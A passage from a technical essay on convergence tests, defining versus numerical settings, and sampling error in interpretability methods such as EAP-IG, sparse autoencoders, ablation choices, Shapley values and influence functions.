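Small differences in CMD are somewhat suspect because the benchmark also approximates an integral. It uses the trapezoid rule, and half of the range lies between its last two circuit sizes, 50% and 100% of the edges, but Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% or 2% of the edges. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 2%, and perfect faithfulness from 5%, would get a CMD of 0.034, about the same as EAP's score on GPT-2 small. For small circuits, the faithfulness curve is more informative than CMD.

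More steps can also make circuits worse. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, replaced EAP-IG's straight path with one that follows the model's gradients and avoids flat regions. On the indirect-object task, with 2.5% of the edges, this raised faithfulness from 62.4% to 80.1%. Four or five steps were enough, and using more than five sometimes lowered faithfulness. But in their formula every step has length one, so adding steps lengthens the path instead of dividing it more finely. The number of steps is therefore part of the method's definition, and there is no reason to expect the scores to converge as steps are added.

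### Good circuits from inaccurate scores

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) is the clearest case of a method that does well at finding circuits but badly at measuring effects. When the softmax redistributes weight among positions, the gradient for an influential attention score can vanish. To deal with this, GIM adjusts the softmax gradient, freezes layer normalisation and normalises the gradients. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which introduced the method, reports state-of-the-art results on finding faithful circuits.

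Zhang and Wang tested GIM on the effects of individual heads. For the five heads with the largest effects, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. But across the attention heads of Pythia-410M, on a different error measure, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. It may improve most estimates while distorting the largest. Zhang and Wang conclude that accuracy for edges and accuracy for components are different goals. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two papers that used different tests. A direct check would score the same GIM run on both tests.

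*RelP* (2025) tests both the accuracy of RelP scores and the faithfulness of circuits found with them. It compares the scores with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in each of eight models. Separately, it finds circuits with 300 samples and tests their faithfulness on 100 others. RelP approximated exact patching better than attribution patching did, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the comparison used Pearson correlation, which can miss errors of scale.

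### Testing the quantity behind the claim

A numerical analyst can accept most of this and still ask for a convergence test. In fluid dynamics, an engineer who reports a reattachment length tests whether that length converges, but doesn't have to show that the velocity converges at every point. Likewise, a researcher who reports a circuit's faithfulness should test whether that faithfulness converges. Hanna and colleagues did this and found a failure at two steps. Their sweep is a good reason not to require converged scores from everyone, though it doesn't justify skipping convergence tests.

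Suppose a researcher wants the ten most important components, and the tenth has a true effect of 0.40 and the eleventh 0.25. If every estimate is within 20% of the truth, the tenth scores at least 0.32 and the eleventh at most 0.30, so the researcher still finds the right ten, though possibly in the wrong order. At this error level, the same is true whenever the tenth effect is more than 1.5 times the eleventh (1.2/0.8).

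Now suppose the effects are closer: component J has a true effect of 0.40, component K has 0.34, and there is room for only one of them in the last place in the circuit. The estimate for K is exact at any number of steps, while the error for J starts at 20% and halves each time the number of steps doubles.

| Steps | Score of J | Score of K | Takes the last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | K |
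| 10 | 0.36 | 0.34 | J |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.34 | J |

At five steps, the researcher wrongly picks K over J. The circuit may work almost as well with K, so the claim that it suffices could still be true, but the claim that K belongs to the mechanism and J doesn't would be false. Real rankings also have borderline cases. For example, attribution patching ranked the GPT-2 head L4H11 just outside the top 26.

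Omitting a single edge can make a circuit unfaithful. In Hanna and colleagues' subject–verb agreement task, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP is essential, but EAP scored it so low that its circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. Yet at around 250 edges, EAP's circuits overlapped more with those from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, even though EAP-IG's were much more faithful. A large overlap between two top-n lists therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

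What needs to settle depends on the claim:

| Claim | What should stop changing as the steps get finer |
|---|---|
| "This circuit suffices" | Its faithfulness, measured by ablation |
| "These are the ten most important edges" | Which edges are in the top ten |
| "This model needs a smaller circuit" | The number of edges needed for a stated faithfulness |
| "This head contributes 30%" | The head's score, which should also match an exact patch |

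A researcher who has already found and tested a circuit doesn't need a sweep to claim that it suffices, because the ablation doesn't use the scores. A claim about the method does need one, for example that EAP-IG finds faithful circuits on a new task. Arora and colleagues found that RelP with one backward pass beat integrated gradients with ten steps in almost all settings when choosing neurons for subject–verb agreement. Without results at 20 or 40 steps, this shows only that RelP beats ten-step integrated gradients.

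The claim that the head contributes 30% requires the most accurate score. If the estimate could be off by 20% of the true value, the head's real contribution is anywhere from 25% to 37.5%. Running EAP-IG with more steps won't necessarily narrow that range, since its scores can converge to something other than the true contribution. It makes more sense to measure the contribution exactly by patching the head.

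Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared circuit sizes in an ordinary GPT-2 small and a robust version trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs. With five-step EAP-IG, the ordinary model reached 70% faithfulness with 512 edges and the robust one with 1,000. At 85%, both needed 1,000. At 90%, the ordinary model needed 4,000 and the robust one still needed 1,000. Elimadi acknowledges testing only certain sizes, so a reported 4,000 means that the true number is above 2,000 and at most 4,000. The difference at 90% is larger than this uncertainty, but the models might also differ at 85%. These ranges don't include any error from using five integration steps.

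Checking for that error should take little time. Zhang and Wang report that EAP-IG scored all of GPT-2 small's edges in 4.9 seconds, while measuring faithfulness at the benchmark's ten circuit sizes took at least 12 minutes. A researcher can score the edges at 5, 10 and 20 steps and compare the resulting circuits before measuring faithfulness. Circuits with the same edges have the same faithfulness on the same prompts, so only circuits that change need another test.

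## Refining an approximation and changing the question

Running EAP-IG with 10 steps instead of 5 gives another approximation of the same average gradient. Replacing the outputs of heads outside a circuit with zeros instead of their means changes the quantity being measured. A paper may list both changes as robustness checks, but only the first can show that a calculation hasn't converged.

The step count is a numerical setting, whose effect should vanish with refinement, and the replacement value is a defining one. A setting is numerical if refining it without end would bring the result to the quantity the study claims to measure, and if one can describe that quantity without mentioning the setting.

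| Setting | Limit the answer should approach | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in integrated gradients | Integral along the path | Numerical |
| Number of prompts | Average over all prompts of the kind | Numerical |
| Baseline in integrated gradients | None | Defining |
| Corrupted prompt | None | Defining |
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | None | Defining |
| Dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder | Disputed | Depends on the claim |

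A convergence test needs more than a series of values running from large to small. Researchers can shrink the noise added to a prompt towards zero, for example, but at zero there is no corruption left to study.

### Neural differential equations

A differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes, and a solver turns that rate into predictions by taking many small steps. In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a network supplies the rate:

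dz/dt = f(z; w),

where z is the state and w stands for the network's parameters. Euler's method, the simplest solver, multiplies the rate by the step size and adds the result to the state. It is a first-order method. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) evaluates the network four times per step and is far more accurate.

If a trained network describes a continuous process, a finer solver should predict at least as well as the one used in training. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* on two synthetic classification tasks and two standard image datasets. Accuracy dropped sharply when models trained with large steps were tested with a finer solver. There was no clear change for models trained with steps below a critical size, which differed between datasets. Testing models with the same steps used in training did not reveal the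 problem, because those trained with large steps then did about as well as the others.

A one-variable case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the data follow dx/dt = x, so that x grows by a factor of 1.1052 every 0.1 units of time. The model is dx/dt = wx, and training uses Euler steps of 0.1, each of which multiplies x by 1 + 0.1w. The fit is perfect when 1 + 0.1w = 1.1052, which gives w = 1.052 instead of the true value, 1. Training has made w too large by just enough to cancel the solver's error. At any other step size the two errors no longer cancel. Starting from x = 1, the predictions for time 1 are off by these amounts:

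| Step size in testing | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −14.3% |
| 0.2 | −4.4% |
| 0.1 (as in training) | 0 |
| 0.05 | +2.5% |
| 0.01 | +4.7% |
| No limit | +5.3% |

With RK4, the same training would find w to within one part in a million.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues turned this into a convergence test:

1. Train the model on data with a fixed spacing, for example 0.1.
2. Predict a held-out trajectory with steps of the same size and record the error.
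3. Repeat the prediction with larger and smaller steps, for example from 10 down to 0.001, and measure the error at times for which there are data.
4. Pass the model if, as the steps shrink, the error levels off at or near the value from step 2, or below it.

They recommend averaging over several starting points. Deciding how near counts as a pass takes judgement, but in practice the failures were obvious because their errors were orders of magnitude larger at small steps. On five systems, including a harmonic oscillator, two pendulums and a swirling fluid, every model trained with Euler's method failed and every model trained with RK4 passed. The two models for each system had the same architecture.

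The failures showed that the Euler models had fitted the spacing of the data as well as the process behind it. The failing pendulum model soon left the true path when run with finer steps from new starting points. The failing fluid model mispredicted the flow between the training snapshots. The problem also occurs outside neural networks. SINDy, a method that fits a short formula to slopes estimated from data, failed the test with first-order slopes and passed with fourth-order ones.

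Claiming that a network has learned a continuous process implies that its predictions will still hold as the solver's step size approaches zero. Someone who only wants a forecast every 0.1 seconds doesn't need this to be true, and can treat the solver and its step size as part of the model.

### Does a larger dictionary approach a fixed set of features?

The nearest thing to a finer grid in interpretability is probably a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions. An SAE tries to separate them. It takes a vector of activations x, computes from it a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as

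x ≈ Wf + b.

Each entry of f is a latent, and the matching column of W is the direction that the latent adds. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in many versions, a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this number from the unknown number of features in the network.

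If the network has a definite list of features, larger dictionaries ought to come closer to matching it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly with eight dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 small.

| Dictionary size | Average active latents | Reconstruction error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
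| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −0.50 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −0.33 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −0.26 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −0.17 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −0.12 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −0.07 |

The reconstruction error seems to be converging, though slowly. On average, each improvement is about 0.72 times the one before, and if that continued, the error would level off a little below 1.

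Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching, and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents without a close counterpart tended to improve the reconstruction. This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, which is compatible with convergence because a coarse grid also misses detail.

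Leask and colleagues' other result is harder to reconcile with a fixed list. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, although it adds no information. To look for latents that combine features in this way, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It described each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein split into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.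 Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

In the main reply, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed features. They prove that, under further conditions on the data, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, beginning with the most common. They tested the prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in every larger dictionary.

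Peng and colleagues also found broad features that disappeared and came back. A latent for the initial letter "a" split into latents for "ab", "ap" and so on as the dictionary grew, then reappeared in the largest dictionaries. This disappearance did not occur when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that the splitting came from too tight a limit on active latents and not from dictionary size alone. The limit may also explain part of their disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose dictionaries had about 35 to 44 active latents at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 in their main runs.

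Still, 70% is a generous figure, because a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, at which one direction accounts for about half of the other's squared length. A persistent latent could also be a compound. One way to test that would be to decompose the directions of the 131,072-latent dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did with theirs.

The sparsity penalty also mattered in small networks trained on a task with a known number of meaningful features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They increased the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons and estimated an effective number of features, which gives little weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. With a penalty of 0.1 or somewhat more, the count levelled off,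 though this doesn't guarantee that the features themselves were stable. At 0.01 the count kept growing, and at 10 the features vanished.

A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. The best match for a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 needed to count as recovery.

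Dictionary size is therefore a numerical setting when researchers claim to have found the network's own features, and they should show that those features persist in larger dictionaries. If they instead offer a useful description at one level of detail, dictionary size is a defining setting, and they need only state it and the sparsity penalty.

### Explanations as a function of precision

One proposal is to report how well an explanation holds at each level of precision, rather than choosing a single level of detail. The explanations range from a table of which words tend to follow which, which accounts for much of a language model's performance, to the full list of weights, which accounts for all of it but explains nothing. Perfect precision is a limit, but few people would want to reach it, because the last gains in performance come partly from memorised passages.

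The proposal is to degrade the model to a chosen level of performance, by adding noise to its weights in a way that keeps the most broadly useful mechanisms, and then test the explanation on the degraded model. Repeating the test at several levels gives a curve showing how much of the model's behavior the explanation accounts for at each level. An explanation might account for nearly everything a heavily degraded model does but much less of what the full model does. Two models degraded to the same performance may have lost different mechanisms, so the method of degrading is itself a defining setting.

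Leask and colleagues provide a simple version of such a curve for SAE dictionaries of different sizes. They replaced the layer's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance survived, with 0% set at the performance with the layer ablated. When ablation meant replacing activations with their mean, the smallest dictionary preserved 87.6% and the largest 97.0%. The scale depends on the choice of ablation, and the same dictionaries preserved 91.5% and 98.0% when it meant replacing activations with zeros.

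### Baselines and corrupted prompts

The baseline in integrated gradients has no finest value. Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The exact attributions for four baselines are:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 6, so the completeness gap is zero and more integration steps would change nothing. The rows differ because each one is for a change from a different baseline. With the baseline (2, 0), only x₂ changes, so it gets all the credit. Similarly, black pixels get no credit when the baseline is a black image, even if the model used them to recognise a black cat.

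Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that an attribution without a stated baseline means as little as a speed without a reference point. They show that an object detector given a completely black image still outputs boxes and class scores. An attribution from that baseline therefore explains how the output differs from those boxes and scores, not from zero. They favour the black image because, they argue, people already describe pictures by comparison with it. This convention is reasonable for pictures but harder to apply to text, where a prompt of all-zero embeddings is unlike any input the model receives in use. They also want to judge attributions by how far they miss their target. This is a good way to check the calculation, but as the four rows show, it can't determine which baseline to use.

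A researcher who doesn't want to depend on one baseline can average over many. The number of baselines is then a numerical setting, because the average approaches a limit as more are added, but the collection they come from is still a defining setting.

Using a different kind of corrupted prompt can also change what patching measures, rather than refine the same measurement. In the indirect-object task, patching with name-swapped prompts measures what switches the model from one name to the other. Patching with prompts that use three unrelated names, and so have no right answer, measures what is needed for the model to favor either name at all.

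### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much these choices matter for circuits that other researchers had published. They list six choices in an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what to replace them with; at which token positions; whether to remove or restore information; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared made the same six choices.

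The main case was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which kept 87% of the logit difference in the original study. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The table lists the changes tested.

| Change from the original method | Effect on the score | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|
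| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% | Defining |
| Replace activations with those from one other prompt instead of a mean | Lower | Defining |
| Ablate at all token positions | Lower | Defining |
| Average each prompt's percentage | Much higher | Defining |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher | Numerical |

The original study computed its ablation means from about seven prompts per sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score kept rising as they added prompts. A mean over one prompt is a resample ablation, which gives lower scores, so a mean over a few prompts falls between resample ablation and mean ablation. A convergence test is appropriate here, and the researcher should add prompts until the score stops changing.

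A two-prompt example shows the effect of averaging percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on the other, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 98% of the model's, but its individual percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On some real prompts, the percentage reached tens of thousands. Even without such outliers, the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit may match the model on average and still fail on many individual prompts.

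The measured accuracy of a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays depended on the replacement value used in ablation. The model chose among three sports, and mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly the 33% expected from guessing. Under resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and led to a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, whose goal was to locate where recall happens, without claiming a full circuit.

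Miller and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known. It computes what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had scored three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods themselves used resample ablation or approximated it, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-based versions of the methods against the resample-ablation circuit, all three were perfect.

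Some of the six choices have a right answer. If a paper describes its circuit as a set of edges at certain token positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions. The choice of replacement value, however, depends on what the researcher wants to explain. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever the model uses to predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that information, so it tests only how the model picks the name.

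### The search for one right ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, dispute that the replacement value is a matter of choice. They argue that ablation can hurt a model both by deleting information that the component carried about the input and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance, so they replace the component's output with the constant that least harms performance on the task.

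Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement that ignores the input can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage of a mixture can't be smaller than that of the best constant. On the indirect-object task, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 11% of that from zero ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 33% of that from mean ablation. By this measure, most of the importance that the usual methods report is spoofing, meaning damage caused by the inserted value rather than by the loss of the component's information.

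This is a good argument for optimal ablation as an answer to one question, namely how well the model could do without the component's information about the input. But the best constant can still supply anything that all the prompts share, including the fact that a name comes next, and it will change if the researcher chooses different prompts. Someone who wants to know how the model decides to produce a name at all needs another method. (The search for the constant also brings in a numerical setting. It starts from the mean and improves by gradient descent, so stopping too early makes the component look more important than it is.)

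*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation for a different reason: it gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. A patch from a paired prompt preserves everything the two prompts have in common, so a circuit can omit the parts that process this shared information and still score well.

### Measuring scope

Since 2024, several papers have repeated their tests with a second kind of ablation, among them *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026). The results vary widely. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value tailored to each prompt. By contrast, *Circuit Condensation* (2026)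 used values from corrupted prompts to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, then tested them with mean ablation. At the same circuit size, the Llama-3.2-1B circuit scored 0.92 and the Llama-3.2-3B circuit scored 0.00.

A sweep over a numerical setting, such as the number of integration steps, helps estimate error. A sweep over a defining setting, such as the type of ablation, measures scope, or how many versions of the question have the same answer. If a circuit scores 0.92 under one ablation and 0.00 under another, both scores may be exactly right. The difference between them shouldn't be treated as an error bar, and their average of 0.46 doesn't correspond to any possible experiment. If the same two scores had come from 5 and 10 integration steps, at least one would have to be wrong. Each score in a sweep over a defining setting still needs its own error bar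 and, where it rests on an approximation, its own convergence test.

Scope is worth reporting because readers tend to drop qualifications. The heads in the addition study matter under every replacement tried, so calling them important without further detail does little harm. The circuit in Llama-3.2-3B works only if the rest of the network receives values from a matched prompt, and a reader who hopes to use it elsewhere needs to know that.

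A sweep can also separate good methods from fragile ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60 with zeros as the replacement and 0.75 with means. The paper's own ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements tested. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes such a sweep a regular part of its method. It reports how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the replacement instead of assuming that one circuit is correct for every replacement.

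The options Miller and colleagues list allow a few hundred combinations, though some make little sense. Nobody can run them all, and a researcher who tried a dozen and published only the best result would make almost any circuit look good. It is more informative to pick, before seeing any scores, the two or three that match plausible readings of the claim, and to report every result.

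## Error bars from sampling

Two runs of the same study can give different results even when the metric, the baseline and the type of ablation are fixed, because each run uses a limited number of prompts and some methods also draw random numbers. An error bar should show how large the difference is likely to be, but error bars can represent several kinds of spread, which mean different things.

### Three kinds of spread

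Suppose a researcher estimates a head's effect on each of 200 prompts and gets 200 different numbers. Part of the spread may come from random sampling inside the method, which would change the estimate even if the same prompt were run twice. Another part is real, because the head matters more in some prompts than in others. A different set of 200 prompts would have given a different average.

| Kind of spread | How to measure it | What reduces it |
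|---|---|---|
| Random sampling inside the method | Rerun the same prompt with new random numbers | More random samples |
| Choice of prompts | Bootstrap over the prompts | More prompts |
| Real variation between prompts | Standard deviation of exact effects | Nothing |

Let b be the average linearisation error, σ the standard deviation of the estimates from prompt to prompt, and ν the standard deviation of one random sample on a single prompt. If the researcher averages over n prompts and takes s random samples on each, the expected squared error of the average is

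b² + σ²/n + ν²/(ns).

Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but not b². In the earlier attribution patching example (b = 0.05, σ = 0.2), going from 100 to 10,000 prompts reduces the typical error, the square root of the sum, only from 0.054 to 0.050. A bootstrap estimates only the terms that contain n, so its error bars leave out b. Guided-AP corrects recurring errors of this kind.

σ itself doesn't shrink as prompts are added, and it shouldn't, since it describes the model. A paper that gives an effect as 0.50 ± 0.25 therefore has to specify what the 0.25 is. If it is the standard deviation across 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of only 0.025.

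The formula also shows how to allocate a fixed number of model runs. For a given total ns, the error is smallest when s is 1 and every run uses a new prompt. Someone explaining a single prediction has only one prompt, so they have to take more random samples instead.

### Shapley values

Shapley values are the best-known attribution method that relies on random sampling. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players, and here the players are the input features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their real values and the others take values drawn from the data. Adding feature i to S changes the output by v(S with i) − v(S), and the Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders of adding the features. An exact calculation requires v for every set, and 30 features have more than a billion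 sets, so programs estimate Shapley values by sampling.

The earlier example, F = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), shows how large the sampling error can be. With absent features set to zero, adding x₁ first changes nothing, and adding x₂ then raises the output by 6. In the other order, x₁ gets the 6. The exact Shapley values are 3 and 3, the same as integrated gradients gave with a zero baseline. A single random order gives one feature 0 and the other 6, and the average over n random orders has a standard error of 3/√n, which is 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.03 after 10,000. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the computation, whereas even a first-order integration rule needs only ten times as much.

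The two credits add up to 6 in every order, so the completeness gap is zero from the first sample and can't be used to measure the error. The gap is also zero for KernelSHAP, a popular method that samples sets of features and fits one number per feature to the outputs by weighted least squares. The fit forces the numbers to add up to the right total.

KernelSHAP originally came with no advice on how many samples to take. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, supplied a stopping rule. They proved that the variance of a slightly different, unbiased version falls in proportion to 1/n, and found the same rate in experiments with the original. Sampling stops when

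largest standard error < t × (largest Shapley value − smallest Shapley value),

with t = 0.01 as a typical choice. To get the standard errors for the original method, they compare several short independent batches and scale the variance down to the full number of samples.

The 1/n rate also makes it possible to forecast how many samples a run will need. If the largest standard error after 1,000 samples is 0.05 and the values span a range of 2, the ratio is 0.025, which is 2.5 times the threshold of 0.01. The run will need about 2.5² × 1,000 = 6,250 samples in total. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts tended to be too high early in a run and became more accurate as the number of samples grew.

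The rule works poorly when all features matter about equally. In the example above, both values are 3, so their true range is zero and the program would almost never stop. The rule can also stop sampling when two features whose values differ by 0.5% of the range could still easily swap places. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, applies the rule to many predictions at once by taking the median across them, so up to half of the predictions can be less precise than the threshold requires.

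Covert and Lee also found that pairing each sampled set with its complement cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average over four datasets. (In the two-feature example, one such pair gives the exact answer.) The original version had negligible bias, and the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples. It is sometimes worth accepting a small b² to get a much smaller variance, provided that someone has measured b.

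Other estimates depend on an iteration that may stop too soon. Influence functions estimate how removing one training example and retraining would change a model's output. This requires solving Hu = g, where g is a gradient and H is the Hessian of the training loss, and the usual solver repeats u ← u + η(g − Hu) on random batches of data. If H were a single number h, then T steps from zero would recover a share 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ of the answer. With η = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is over 99.9% for h = 100 but about 10% for h = 1, so stopping early recovers little of the answer in directions of low curvature. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, concluded that the estimates are often wrong for deep networks. Later work attributed some of the error to the solver. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating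 influence functions*, derived the solver's settings from H instead of guessing them, and recommended step counts ranging from 150 for a small image model to 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, solved the equation more accurately and raised the correlation with actual retraining from 0.25 to 0.6 on a convolutional network, although some of the gain may come from averaging over several trained models. However, on a network small enough for an exact solution, Basu and colleagues found that the approximate solver made only a marginal difference, while training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

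### How far circuits move when the prompts change

Méloux and colleagues measured all three kinds of spread for circuits in three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) on three tasks (indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than).

One study first measured exact effects by patching every edge of GPT-2 small on every prompt. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When edge attribution patching (EAP) was used to estimate the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The study concludes that gradient estimates add a lot of noise to effects that already vary across prompts.

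The first half of this finding is real variation and needs no remedy. The second half is harder to interpret because the ratio of standard deviation to mean can rise when the mean falls. EAP's estimates generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their mean was smaller by a larger factor. For example, if an edge's exact effects have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and EAP's estimates have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.5 even though the estimates are less spread out. Some of the apparent noise may therefore be bias, which more prompts can't remove.

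A high ratio also matters less for averages than for single prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 400 prompts give an average with a standard error of 5%. Edges with similar averages take more prompts to tell apart. If two averages differ by 10% and the edges vary independently, the difference reaches two standard errors at about 800 prompts. Among 32,491 edges, many such pairs are likely to be near the cutoff for entering the circuit.

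To measure how much circuits vary with the sample, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task, reran EAP-IG on each, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. The mean was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means that they share about 72% of their edges. The mean was 0.790 when they used newly generated datasets instead, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

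The individual values vary widely around the averages. In the table, overlap is the mean Jaccard index, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
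| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama, indirect objects | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-Instruct, indirect objects | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, so it is odd that new datasets give more stable circuits than a bootstrap does. The circuit errors on Llama's indirect-object task fall from 0.66 to 0.15, so the new datasets probably differ from the original in more than the random draw. If so, the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 can't show that sampling matters more than wording.

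Changing the method changed the circuits more than changing the data did. On Llama-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations with their median circuit. On the indirect-object task, the circuit found by averaging gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts had an overlap of 0.071 with the median circuit. On Greater-Than, the lowest overlap was 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. The amplitude is a defining setting, and they describe changing it as changing the experimental question. But the noise drawn at a given amplitude is random sampling inside the method, so a researcher who wants to work near 0.2 can average over more draws.

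They recommend that papers report the overlap under at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Papers that fall short would have to add a warning.

### Do these circuits do anything?

The circuits behind these numbers are small. The seven Llama-Instruct circuits have between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the task, while 1% of the edges in the much smaller GPT-2 would be 325. The overlap of 0.071 comes from a circuit of nine edges and one of six that share one edge out of 14 distinct edges. Even two six-edge circuits that share five edges would fail the proposed standard, with a Jaccard index of 5/7, or 0.71.

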